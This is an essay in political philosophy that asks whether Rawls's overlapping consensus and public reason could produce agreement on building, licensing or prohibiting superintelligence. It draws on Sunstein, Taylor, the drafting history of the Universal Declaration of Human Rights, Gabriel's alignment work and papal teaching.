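# Overlapping consensus and public reason as routes to agreement on superintelligence

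## The disagreement over superintelligence and Rawls's two proposals

Overlapping consensus and public reason are two ideas from the later work of the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002). Both address the problem that people who disagree about God, morality and the good life have to live under common rules. Rawls was thinking mainly of constitutions and religious liberty, but the same problem arises with superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence that outperforms all humans at most or all cognitive tasks. If a government lets anyone build superintelligence, or forbids everyone from building it, that decision applies to Catholics, Muslims, utilitarians and people with no settled outlook, and it is hard to imagine all of them accepting the same argument for it.

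### Superintelligence, tools and four policies

Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly. Hardin (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI, uses the term in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* for any AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, reserve it for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The difference would matter more to a lawyer drafting a treaty than to someone deciding whether superintelligence should exist.

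Both contrast superintelligence with tools, AI systems that solve particular problems while people set the aims and keep control. Hardin mentions tools for health, energy and education. The difference is who is in charge, and tools can also be harmful. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group worried about AI catastrophe, think that increasingly capable tools could already bring police-state surveillance, new biological weapons and economic upheaval. They think humanity would probably survive these harms, and they are more afraid of a system that stops being a passive tool and becomes capable enough to disempower humanity permanently.

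In practice, it is hard to allow better AI tools while preventing superintelligence. An AI no better than a human researcher might still automate AI research and so lead to superintelligence. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would therefore halt development before that point. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and monitor those above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24. Under this treaty, people who want better tools but not superintelligence would have to give up some of the better tools, though they could keep using the ones they have.

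Scher and colleagues list five approaches to the danger of superintelligence, including a joint global project and a race to build it before one's opponents do. Four policies cover most of the moral positions.

| Policy | Who may build superintelligence today | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | Any developer, within ordinary law | New legislation |
| Licensed building | A developer that satisfies a public authority | The authority refuses or withdraws the licence |
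| Conditional prohibition | Nobody | Stated conditions come true, such as proven safety and public support |
| Permanent ban | Nobody | Nothing, including proof of safety |

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for the conditional prohibition, which people easily confuse with the policies on either side of it. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, told Hardin that it is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That sounds a lot like licensing, but a licence goes to one developer who passes a test, whereas the prohibition lifts for everyone or for no one. It lifts only when science and public opinion meet conditions that no single developer can bring about.

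A conditional prohibition lasts as long as a permanent ban if its conditions are never met, but its supporters may want something quite different. One signatory, in *The perpetual technological cage*, supports the prohibition because, without a global consensus, everybody would share the risks of superintelligence but only some would share the benefits. This person apparently wants those benefits to arrive one day, on fair terms, and a permanent ban would rule them out.

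### Why estimates of risk do not settle the choice

Much of the public argument is about probability. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome once AI can outperform humans on all tasks. If the disagreement were only about these probabilities, better evidence should narrow it.

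Even if everyone agreed on 10%, they could disagree about whether to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues find that figure unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who expects superintelligence to end most disease could accept the same figure and still want to go ahead, perhaps because she gives great weight to people who are suffering now and little to generations who may never exist. They disagree about how bad extinction would be and what humanity may risk to avoid other evils, and religions and moral philosophies have views on both questions.

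Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, both signed the 2025 statement, and Hardin quotes both. Bengio wants to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which in his view means first learning how to design systems that cannot harm people and giving the public a much stronger say. A convincing proof of safety and a willing public would resolve his stated objections. They may not resolve Moore's, because he calls the creation of such machines immoral and completely unnecessary, as well as too dangerous. He could mean that building superintelligence is immoral because it is dangerous; the quotation is too short to tell. But he could also mean that people have no business making minds greater than their own, however well it turns out. On that reading, the two men support the same policy today but would disagree about building superintelligence once the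 policy's conditions were met.

### The problem of *Political Liberalism*

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) assumed that the members of a well-ordered society share a whole moral outlook as well as a conception of justice, as he later admitted in *Justice as Fairness* (2001). He came to think this unrealistic for any free society, so in *Political Liberalism* (1993) he asked how a society of free and equal citizens can remain just and stable over time when reasonable but incompatible religious, philosophical and moral doctrines divide them.

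Rawls calls such an outlook a comprehensive doctrine. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) defines a view as comprehensive when it includes conceptions of what is valuable in human life, ideals of personal virtue and so on, which guide much of a person's conduct and, at the limit, all of it. Examples include Catholicism, utilitarianism, Marxism and the liberal philosophies of Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill. Rawls gives secular doctrines no privileges for being secular. He also grants that most people probably hold nothing so systematic, but a loose mix of religious convictions, loyalties and moral beliefs.

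Reasonable pluralism is the disagreement between sensible doctrines that arises under free institutions. Rawls treats it as permanent because people who may think and worship as they like reach different conclusions, and only an oppressive state could hold them all to a single doctrine. For example, he thinks medieval society, united in one faith, needed the Inquisition to suppress heresy, and that a society united around utilitarianism would need something similar.

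In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) explains why honest people who argue in good faith can fail to converge, even though natural scientists mostly do in the long run. He attributes this to the "burdens of judgement", the ordinary obstacles to reasoning well about hard questions. The evidence is complex and points in different directions. People who agree on which considerations matter still weigh them differently. Concepts are vague and run into hard cases. The whole course of a person's life shapes how she assesses evidence and values, and no two lives are the same. Both sides often have good moral considerations of different kinds, with no obvious way to combine them.

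All of these burdens apply to superintelligence, some in an extreme form. Forecasts of how a superintelligence would behave rely on extrapolation from weaker systems. The first condition in the 2025 statement depends on the phrase "safely and controllably", which is very vague for a legal standard. A pastor and a machine-learning engineer have learned to notice different things over their careers.

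Rawls does not conclude from any of this that such questions have no true answers, or that nobody can know them. He also sets aside simpler explanations of disagreement, such as self-interest and stupidity, because he wants to know how reasonable people come to differ. His account therefore leaves out part of the superintelligence dispute. Scher and colleagues describe the companies as stuck in a collective action problem, and mention that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. The burdens of judgement may explain why Bengio and Moore differ, but they do little to explain such a race, which could continue even if the developers shared every moral belief.

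### Legitimacy under deep disagreement

Permanent disagreement is a problem because the state enforces its laws and most people cannot realistically leave. In a democracy, the power behind the law belongs to all citizens together, so Rawls asks when they may rightly use it on one another. His answer is the liberal principle of legitimacy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* quotes in full. By this principle, political power is fully proper only when citizens exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all of them, as free and equal, "may reasonably be expected to endorse" in the light of ideas acceptable to their common human reason.

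"Reasonable" has a special sense in that sentence. Reasonable citizens offer one another fair terms of cooperation and keep to them, even when this disadvantages them, provided others do the same. They also accept the burdens of judgement, and so they will not use the law to force their own doctrine on people who reject it, though they may still believe it is true. The principle concerns what such people could endorse rather than what everyone does endorse, so someone who wants the state to impose his faith has no veto.

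In *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, the political philosopher Gerald Gaus describes two citizens, Alpha and Beta, who hold reasonable doctrines that they cannot reconcile. Nobody can reasonably expect Alpha to endorse Beta's doctrine or, therefore, a constitution whose justification depends on it. Every reasonable doctrine has some citizen who reasonably rejects it, so no doctrine can justify the constitution. Rawls's solution is a political conception, a set of principles for shared institutions that people can state without relying on any comprehensive doctrine. He bases it on ideas already present in democratic life, chiefly that citizens are free and equal and that society ought to be a fair system of cooperation.

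The argument counts against banning superintelligence on the grounds that only God may create minds, and equally against a public programme to build it on the grounds that greater intelligence is humanity's destiny.

Gaus then asks why only complete doctrines should give people grounds for complaint if most people have no complete doctrine. Alpha may reject Beta's proposal because of one reasonable belief that is mostly independent of Alpha's other beliefs. The important distinction would then be between what reasonable people dispute and what they do not. This seems right, and it helps the citizen who feels strongly that machines should not outrank people but has no theology to support that view. It also makes agreement harder to reach, because reasonable people dispute nearly everything about superintelligence, including whether anyone can make it safe. A rule that avoided every disputed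 belief would have very little basis.

### Overlapping consensus, modus vivendi and public reason

An overlapping consensus exists when people with opposing comprehensive doctrines support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of religious freedom. The Second Vatican Council affirmed it on the basis of human dignity, as known through scripture and reason, while a Muslim or an atheist might affirm it for reasons that don't depend on the Council.

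A modus vivendi is a truce that each party keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. Rawls compares it to a treaty between rival states, and to toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when both groups still believed that a ruler should repress heresy. To tell a truce from a consensus, he imagines one side becoming dominant and asks whether it would still support the agreed rule.

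Public reason is the requirement that people justify basic political decisions by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls applies it to judges, legislators, other officials and candidates for office when they argue about fundamental political questions, and he says voters should think as if they were legislators. It does not apply to sermons, newspapers or dinner-table arguments, and it is a moral duty that the law does not enforce. A judge who based a marriage ruling on Leviticus would violate it, because many reasonable citizens do not accept Leviticus as an authority.

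Overlapping consensus and modus vivendi describe who supports a rule and why. Public reason concerns which arguments may justify the rule when officials impose it. A country can have an overlapping consensus on a rule even if officials breach public reason in defending it. This would happen if every major tradition supported a conditional prohibition on moral grounds, but the responsible minister defended it in parliament only from scripture. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the minister defends licensed building entirely in terms of public safety and the general welfare, while half the population thinks building superintelligence is wicked and complies because it lost the vote. Her arguments may satisfy public reason, but the policy has no overlapping consensus behind it and will be in trouble after the next election.

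Rawls developed both ideas for the constitution of a single democratic society, which he treated for simplicity as closed to the outside. He expected a consensus to grow slowly, often out of a truce. A rule about one technology that would have to hold in Beijing as well as in Washington is very different. Could people who hold opposing comprehensive doctrines still support one of the four policies through an overlapping consensus, or justify it to one another by public reason? If so, which policy, which people, and for how long?

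## How an overlapping consensus forms, and whether it can form around one world policy

An overlapping consensus begins with a political conception stated on its own terms, which Rawls calls a "freestanding" view in *Political Liberalism*. For instance, someone who thinks of society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people can argue from that idea to liberty of conscience without taking any view on salvation.

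Once the principles are set out, each citizen compares them with what she already believes and, if all goes well, finds her own grounds for accepting them. Rawls likens the shared principles to theorems, which people can reach from different premises. In his model case, one person accepts the principles because her religion includes an account of free faith that leads to toleration. Another derives them from the liberal philosophy of Kant or Mill. A third has no system and holds the political principles directly, alongside other values that she has never put in order. She thinks that under reasonably good conditions political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Most actual citizens are probably more like her than like the other two.

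Rawls insists on this order. If drafters started from existing doctrines and looked for wording that all their adherents could accept, they would produce a bargain that reflected each doctrine's strength, which he calls being political in the wrong way. A statement on superintelligence would have this fault if its drafters chose each word to attract signatures, though the signatories might later find better reasons for supporting it.

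Someone could also try starting from a freestanding argument. Free and equal citizens share final control over the rules they live under. A system that outperforms them at every task, and that they could not correct, might end that control for good. So nobody may build a system that capable until the builders can show that people could still correct it and the public agrees. This is only a sketch, and people will dispute the "might", but it doesn't depend on claims about souls or the destiny of intelligence, and a Catholic and a Kantian could each look for their own reasons to accept it.

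Pomona College's *Public Reason*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Rawls's supposition that all the main historical religions can support toleration, "except for certain kinds of fundamentalism". But believers have had centuries to think about toleration, whereas they have to reason about superintelligence from older teachings on other subjects.

### How a truce turns into a consensus

Critics called the idea of an overlapping consensus utopian, and Rawls replied by describing how one could form. People might at first accept liberal principles reluctantly, because the alternative is endless civil war, as Catholics and Protestants accepted toleration after the Reformation. Rawls thinks this reluctant acceptance can grow into sincere support because most people have never worked out whether their political principles follow from their religion, are merely compatible with it, or conflict with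 it. A woman can therefore come to value toleration for its effects in her town long before she asks what her church teaches about it. If she later notices a conflict, she may well revise the religious belief and keep the political one. Rawls suggests that doctrines of free faith arise partly because it is hard to believe in the damnation of people with whom one has long cooperated on fair terms.

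The mechanism depends on trust. People do their part in arrangements they think are fair if they are reasonably sure that others will too. They trust others more when they see them trying, and this trust grows as cooperation continues. Good institutions help by settling the basic liberties once and for all, so nobody has a reason to continue old quarrels in the hope of a better bargaining position later.

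In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls adds a stage called a constitutional consensus between the truce and the overlapping consensus. Citizens at this stage sincerely accept some liberal principles, mostly about elections and the political rights that elections depend on, but agree on little else. He compares the two kinds of consensus by their depth, breadth and specificity.

| | Constitutional consensus | Overlapping consensus |
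|---|---|---|
| Depth (how far down the agreement goes) | Citizens accept the principles but share no idea of society or the person behind them | Citizens also share the idea of society as fair cooperation between free and equal people |
| Breadth (how much it covers) | Democratic procedures and the rights they need | The basic institutions as a whole, including freedom of conscience, fair opportunity and essential needs |
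| Specificity (how many conceptions of justice it leaves open) | A wide and unsettled range | A small family of liberal conceptions or, at the limit, one |

Ordinary politics pushes a society from the middle column to the right-hand one. A party that wants a majority has to persuade people outside its own church or class, so it develops arguments that outsiders can accept, and the agreement gets deeper. The agreement gets broader because, with fair elections alone, a majority could still restrict worship or leave some people too poor to take part in politics. It gets more specific as rival liberal conceptions compete and people discard some of them.

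Rawls is least confident about how specific an overlapping consensus can be. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen, in *Reflections on Democracy's Fragility*, quotes his warning that a full overlapping consensus may be impossible if the competing liberal conceptions rest on, and encourage, deeply conflicting economic and political interests. Cohen explains that Rawls usually thought conflicts of interest were easier to resolve than conflicts about the highest things, provided people already agree to some extent about justice. Superintelligence involves both kinds of conflict, since some parties have fortunes at stake and others think it concerns humanity's place in creation.

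By these measures, an agreement that "people must stay in control of AI" would be weak. It would be shallow if the parties had no common idea of why control matters, and narrow if it covered the largest training runs but not who owns the results. It would be unspecific because supporters of licensed development and supporters of a permanent ban could both sign it.

The larger problem is that Rawls expects the process to take generations, and it depends on repeated experience of other people's good behaviour. A town that expelled its Protestants in 1600 did terrible harm, but toleration could survive elsewhere and the town could later repent. With superintelligence, a single breach might leave no chance to recover. A developer might also train a system in secret, and then others could not see the good conduct that is supposed to build trust. Inspections could provide some of that evidence,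 but the parties would then be starting with verification, as rival states do, and hoping that conviction comes later.

### What the stability test tests

Rawls distinguishes a consensus from a truce by asking whether a party that became dominant would still keep to the terms. This test holds everyone's doctrine fixed and changes only the distribution of power, but people easily mistake it for a requirement that nobody ever change their mind. An AI company fails the test if it supports a conditional prohibition while its rivals are ahead and drops its support when it takes the lead. A physicist who supports the prohibition until somebody proves that superintelligence can be safe, and then wants to build it, does not fail, because she responded to evidence rather than power, and the prohibition itself provides for this. A supporter who converts to another religion and then stops supporting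 the prohibition does not fail either, since the test does not apply to people who revise their doctrines.

Rawls doubts that having moral grounds is enough for utilitarians to join an overlapping consensus. He suggests that the best way to maximise total welfare might sometimes be to suppress the liberties of a few, and nothing in classical utilitarianism rules this out. He hopes utilitarians can support equal liberty indirectly, as a means to the greatest welfare, but he can't promise it.

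The same worry applies to superintelligence. A utilitarian might support a prohibition because she thinks reckless people would otherwise win the race. If her own group then pulls ahead, and she believes, perhaps correctly, that it is more careful than the others, the expected value of building rises and she now favours it. Her reasons are moral throughout, yet she keeps the agreement only while her group is behind. A supporter who thinks no group may impose such a risk on everyone else without their consent would still favour the prohibition, because her group's lead does not give it that consent. To judge whether a group's moral support for a policy will last, one therefore has to know whether its reasons depend on who is winning.

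### From the principles of a constitution to a single policy

Rawls meant overlapping consensus for constitutional essentials and basic justice, and he did not expect it to settle everything. Equal liberty of conscience takes religious truth off the political agenda, so majorities may no longer vote on it. Equal civil liberties do the same for slavery and serfdom. But Rawls writes that several controversies, including policy on "the use of nuclear weapons", remain even when citizens agree on principles and cannot be removed from politics.

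Superintelligence policy looks more like nuclear policy than like the question of slavery. It requires estimates of danger and guesses about rivals, which reasonable people can dispute even when they agree about justice. A supporter of a permanent ban might answer that it is exactly like slavery, because a machine that ruled over people would end their equal freedom. If so, all citizens could agree that nobody may build a machine to rule over them, but still disagree about whether a given system would be such a machine. A shared constitutional principle might therefore rule out some uses of superintelligence without settling the choice between licensed building and a conditional prohibition.

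In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) notes that Rawls is interested in people who disagree about particulars but can agree on abstractions. Sunstein wants to explain how people who disagree about abstractions can still agree on particulars, and he calls the results incompletely theorized agreements. For example, people may support a law to protect endangered species because they feel obligations to nature, because they value stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might contain a useful medicine. They agree on the law and on some low-level explanation of it without settling their deeper disagreements.

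His best example is the United States Sentencing Commission, which had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people wanted it to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but its seven members ranked them differently. Others wanted it to choose sentences that would deter crime at an acceptable cost, but no evidence linked detailed differences in sentences to differences in crime. So the commission gave up on a theory of punishment. It started from the average of judges' past sentences and gave modest reasons for departing from it in some cases.

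Sunstein lists many advantages of this approach. It lets people with little time reach decisions, and it lets them avoid attacking one another's deepest commitments when they don't need to. People who lose a decision may win the next one, and nobody has declared their whole view of the world inadmissible. The agreement can also change as people learn. He admits that an agreement reached this way may be wrong, and that the Sentencing Commission may have copied the prejudices of earlier judges.

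Yoshua Bengio and Johnnie Moore come close to Sunstein's model, since they support the same prohibition for what seem to be different reasons. But the model fits superintelligence less well than it fits sentencing, because the commission had decades of sentences to average, while a committee on superintelligence would have no past decisions to copy. Sunstein also designed his account mainly for judges, who have to decide cases and have no electoral mandate for grand theories. He thinks legislatures may use grand theories freely, and sometimes should, and he credits such theories with a part in the Civil War, the New Deal and the women's movement. A decision about superintelligence seems closer to these than to a speeding case.

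He also describes the opposite kind of incomplete agreement, in which people accept a general principle, such as that murder is wrong, but disagree about what it implies for abortion. American legislators have often created regulatory agencies this way, by requiring that rules be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety" and leaving others to decide what those words mean. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers agreement on abstractions crucial to making constitutions and agreement on particular practices crucial to living under them.

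A conditional prohibition combines a particular agreement with an abstract one. The parties agree that nobody may build superintelligence now. They also agree that the prohibition ends when the technology is safe and the public supports it, but they have not agreed on what would count as safety or public support. The first agreement is fairly easy to reach and may last for years. The disagreement returns when an official has to decide whether the conditions are met, and by then a lot of money will probably depend on the decision.

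In 2021 the researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed using incompletely theorized agreements for AI policy. They worried about a split between people who studied existing harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people who studied the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. They feared that policymakers would treat the two camps as competing interest groups and listen to neither. They pointed to nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 had turned the field into a caricature, and contrasted it with missile defence, where scientists who stuck to concrete goals had helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

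Stix and Maas thought such agreements suitable when a disagreement will not end soon and action is urgent. They suggested, for example, that both camps could support a law limiting AI systems that manipulate people, one because it objects to surveillance for profit and the other because it fears that some group could one day fix its own values in place forever. They suggested similar agreements on disinformation, norms for publishing risky research, and military AI, where a mixed coalition already existed.

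They acknowledged that such an agreement can break down suddenly, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They thought the worst outcome would be an agreement on vague principles such as "responsible AI", which would neither settle the theoretical dispute nor produce a usable rule. This last warning applies to much of what people say about superintelligence, but less to a treaty with a numerical limit on training runs, like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

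The 2021 proposal was easier to agree on than a prohibition on superintelligence. Both camps wanted more regulation, and most of the suggested laws would not require either camp to give up anything it valued. A prohibition would require some people to give up what they most hope for from the technology.

Sunstein's account of incompletely theorized agreements also lacks Rawls's test. It doesn't distinguish a party that joins because its deepest beliefs require the rule from one that joins because the rule is convenient for now. This hardly matters for a sentencing guideline, because a court can apply it to people who dislike it. No court has that power over the governments and companies that could build superintelligence, so their reasons for complying matter a great deal.

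### From one society to the world

Rawls hoped from the start to extend his theory to relations between states. Following Kant, he rejected a world government because he thought it would either be an oppressive autocracy or suffer constant civil wars. He preferred a confederation with its own principles, which he described in *The Law of Peoples* (1999).

The parties to this agreement are peoples, meaning societies with their own governments and some moral character, rather than individuals. Rawls proposes eight principles for them. Peoples are free, independent and equal. They must keep their treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, fight only in self-defence and observe limits on how they fight. They must also honour human rights and help societies too poor or disorganised to govern themselves decently.

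Rawls does not require every member to be liberal. A "decent" people may have an official religion and reserve high office for its followers, as his imaginary Muslim country Kazanistan does. But it must not be aggressive, it must secure basic human rights, and its officials must sincerely believe that its laws serve the common good. It must also consult its members, though it may do so through the groups they belong to rather than by giving each person an equal vote. He thinks such a people would accept the eight principles for reasons of its own.

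To make this possible, Rawls shortens the list of human rights. His list includes the right to life, with the means of subsistence and security; freedom from slavery and forced labour; enough liberty of conscience to protect religious minorities; personal property; and the treatment of like cases alike. In a footnote, he accepts articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, subject to questions of interpretation. That leaves out articles 19 (free expression), 20 (assembly) and 21 (elections). Many liberal critics think he conceded too much, since his theory does not support a dissident in Kazanistan who wants a vote.

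A treaty on superintelligence could use the short list, because peoples with very different governments would have a common reason to restrict superintelligence if it threatened everyone's life. The condition of public support is harder to apply. In a liberal democracy, it probably means a majority in polls or a vote. In Kazanistan, it might mean that the leaders of recognised groups were consulted and accepted the outcome. Rawls might accept both, but a treaty has to specify whose support counts, and a liberal people might not trust a consultation in which the government chose the groups.

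Rawls calls aggressive states that are neither liberal nor decent "outlaw states" and argues that other peoples must keep some nuclear weapons as long as such states exist. An advocate of racing to build superintelligence could argue by the same reasoning that decent peoples need it first. But a nuclear weapon stays where its owner puts it and has no aims of its own. If nobody can control superintelligence, holding it does not deter others the way holding a missile does. Still, Rawls's theory doesn't promise an overlapping consensus that includes every state able to build superintelligence. With states outside the consensus, there could at most be a modus vivendi.

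The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor is more hopeful about agreement across cultures. He presented *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996) at a workshop in Bangkok, when several Asian leaders were rejecting human rights as a Western idea. In it, he says a genuine world consensus would be something like Rawls's, but between whole civilisations and about norms of conduct.

He then separates three things that Western talk of rights combines: a norm, such as that governments should not kill or torture people; a legal form, in which individuals own rights that they can claim in court or waive; and a justification, which is a philosophy that gives individuals and their consent great importance. Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, objected that the Western model was dangerously individualistic and dissolved communities. Taylor thinks this objection confuses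 the legal form with the philosophy, and that a society might adopt one without the other. He also sees no need to agree on a master value such as "human dignity", which one scholar had proposed and another had rejected as too Western, if people agree on what governments may do.

Taylor's main example is Thailand, where reforming Buddhists supported democracy and human rights from a doctrine of non-violence that has little to do with Locke. According to the Carnegie Council's workshop report, *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), Taylor advised outsiders not to present new norms such as gender equality as a radical break with a culture's past, because this provokes a backlash. Another participant, Donald Emmerson, pointed out that authoritarian states leave little room for the open discussion that Taylor's method needs. If a government controls what its religious leaders may say,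 outsiders cannot easily tell whether those leaders found their own grounds for a norm or were given them by the government.

In Taylor's terms, the norm for superintelligence could be that nobody builds it for now. Some countries might enforce this by licensing computer chips and others by directly controlling their laboratories, and Confucians and Catholics could justify it differently. But legal forms can vary much less here than they can for human rights. When a country protects free speech weakly, its own citizens suffer most and protection elsewhere stays intact, whereas a country with weak limits on AI development may build the superintelligence that every other country has forbidden. So the parties would have to agree on definitions, thresholds and inspections in far more detail than a declaration of rights requires.

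### The human rights precedent

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the most famous case of agreement on norms without agreement on reasons. Its history is messier than the popular story, in which UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, asked the world's thinkers about human rights, found that all cultures shared the underlying principles, and so cleared the way for the Declaration.

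In March and April 1947, UNESCO sent a survey about human rights to between 150 and 170 people and institutions. Around sixty replied, according to the anthropologist Mark Goodale's account in the UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). They included Gandhi, Aldous Huxley, the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce and the Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-Shu. The art historian Herbert Read thought it futile to discuss human rights before curing human aggression. A committee of experts met in Paris in June to discuss the replies and sent a report to the UN Commission on Human Rights, which was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights under Eleanor Roosevelt.

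Most of the commission's members did not know that UNESCO had been running a survey, and some were angry. In December 1947 they voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to circulate the report to member states or use it in the drafting. UNESCO published some of the replies in 1949, but many others stayed in the archives. Goodale's *Letters to the Contrary* prints 22 more, along with some refusals. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, declined because he thought the time for general resolutions about liberty was over. The survey drew sixty replies, mostly from intellectuals whom UNESCO had selected, which could hardly have demonstrated that human rights are universal. Goodale concludes that it did not, although scholars in the 1990s often cited it as if it had.

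The best-known remark about the affair comes from Jacques Maritain, the French Catholic philosopher who introduced UNESCO's 1949 volume. In his introduction, Maritain describes a meeting of a UNESCO national commission where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed on condition that nobody asked them why. The philosopher V. Bradley Lewis instead has Maritain himself replying to a question that we can agree on the rights "provided no one asks us why".

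Maritain still thought the reasons mattered. Taylor quotes him as "quite certain" that his own justification of human rights was the only one with a firm foundation in truth, and as happy to agree in practice with people who were equally certain of theirs. This position is very close to overlapping consensus. The anecdote is less close, because people who refuse to say why they support a rule might have a deep conviction or none at all, and the stability test requires knowing why they support it.

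The drafters followed something like Rawls's method. Roosevelt recalls in *The Promise of Human Rights* that her fellow officers included P. C. Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon. When Brazil's delegation proposed that article 1 describe human beings as created in the image of God, Chang objected, and Brazil withdrew the proposal. The final article attributes reason and conscience to all human beings but leaves out where these come from, so Christians, Confucians and atheists could each supply their own explanation.

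On 10 December 1948, the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The Soviet Union and five other communist states abstained, complaining among other things that the text neglected the sovereignty of states and did too little against fascism. South Africa, which was building apartheid, also abstained. So did Saudi Arabia, which objected to the provisions on marriage and on the freedom to change one's religion. Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, speaking for Pakistan, cited the Quran in defense of that freedom. The two delegations appealed to the same religion and reached opposite conclusions, so one can't predict a government's vote from its country's religion. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

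The Declaration was not a binding treaty, so nobody had to act on it. When governments tried to turn it into law, they produced two separate treaties in 1966, one for civil and political rights and one for economic and social rights. The United States ratified only the first, and China only the second. In 1990 the Organisation of the Islamic Conference adopted its own declaration in Cairo, which makes all rights subject to Islamic law. Goodale describes the argument over "Asian values" a few years later, in which the Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan held that the extent of rights depends on each people's history. Aryeh Neier of Human Rights Watch thought this was a sophisticated excuse for authoritarian rule.

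Taylor's essay suggested that the Thai monarchy's prestige, which had helped to end military violence in 1973 and 1992, might protect people as courts do in the West. The UN human rights office later criticised Thailand's harsh penalties for insulting the monarchy. The Nation's *Buddhism and human rights* (2012) reports that some Thais responded that human rights were a Western concept. In the UN office's view, the institution that was supposed to secure the norm in a Thai form had become an example of its violation.

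The Declaration still had some success. It gave dissidents a text to quote at governments that had voted for it, and it has influenced many later constitutions and treaties. It could do this slowly and with exceptions, but a prohibition on superintelligence couldn't tolerate many exceptions. Eight abstentions did little damage to the Declaration, whereas a single abstention by a country with leading AI laboratories might make a prohibition pointless. The human rights precedent therefore gives reason to hope that opposed traditions can agree on a text, but less reason to hope that they will apply it in the same way.

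### Which values AI should follow

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, brought overlapping consensus into the study of AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Alignment means getting an AI system to act in accordance with the right goals or values. Gabriel argues that people should look for principles that are fair to people with different moral beliefs and that such people could endorse on reflection, rather than wait for philosophers to discover the true morality. One way he considers to find these principles is through a global overlapping consensus. He thinks human rights are the most promising candidate for this, because African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thinkers have all found grounds for them. Another is to have people choose principles from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they don't know what position they will occupy. He also discusses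 combining people's views through voting or similar procedures.

Gabriel's later work focuses more on fair procedure and justice. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that AI systems now help to shape society's basic institutions, so Rawls's principles of justice apply to them. He and his colleagues also ran experiments on the veil of ignorance, published in 2023. Participants who chose a principle for an AI assistant without knowing their own position in a group chose to help the worst-off members more often than participants who knew their position. With Geoff Keeling, he has since argued that alignment should mean treating the claims of everyone affected fairly, not just matching a user's intentions.

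Gabriel asks how a system should behave, which assumes that there will be one, so none of this settles whether anyone should build superintelligence. If the whole world agreed that AI must respect human rights, someone who wanted no special rule for superintelligence could accept this. So could someone who wanted a permanent ban because they believed any superintelligence would violate human rights. People could also agree to a prohibition while disagreeing completely about what values a superintelligence should have, and they might even agree to it because of that disagreement.

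The safety condition connects the two questions. A developer who wants the prohibition lifted has to show that a system would be safe, and what people mean by "safe" depends partly on their values. A system that kept everyone healthy by running their lives for them would be safe in one sense, but many people would consider it a disaster. The parties to a conditional prohibition could sign it without answering Gabriel's question, but they would need at least a partial answer before they could agree to lift it.

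## What religious and secular traditions say about building superintelligence

In Rawls's approach, each citizen looks for her own reasons to support a rule, so agreement on superintelligence depends partly on what people in different traditions already believe. Few religious texts on AI mention superintelligence, and readers usually have to infer which of the four policies the writer would support. The texts also differ in authority, since a pope teaches on behalf of his church, while an essay by a Muslim or Buddhist scholar isn't binding on anyone.

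### Catholic teaching

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter of papal teaching, contrasts two building projects in the Bible. The people of Babel build their tower to make a name for themselves, with one language, one technology and no reference to God. Nehemiah returns to ruined Jerusalem, listens to the families there and gives each of them a section of the wall to rebuild. Leo uses these stories throughout the encyclical to ask who takes part in building AI and whom it serves. He does not oppose technology itself, and writes that innovation can be a way to take part in God's act of creation.

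In chapter three he turns to transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings through technology, and posthumanism, whose radical adherents look forward to humanity entering a new evolutionary stage. He objects mainly to the outlook behind them. He argues that when people see the human being as something to perfect or surpass, they more easily accept that some lives are worth less, and the most vulnerable suffer for the sake of improving the species. He also thinks that people learn compassion through limits such as illness, failure and old age, and become more open to one another and to God. In his view, it is right to relieve suffering, but eliminating it entirely would also eliminate love and desire. Christians also hope to become "more than human", but they expect this to come through God's grace, which technology cannot supply.

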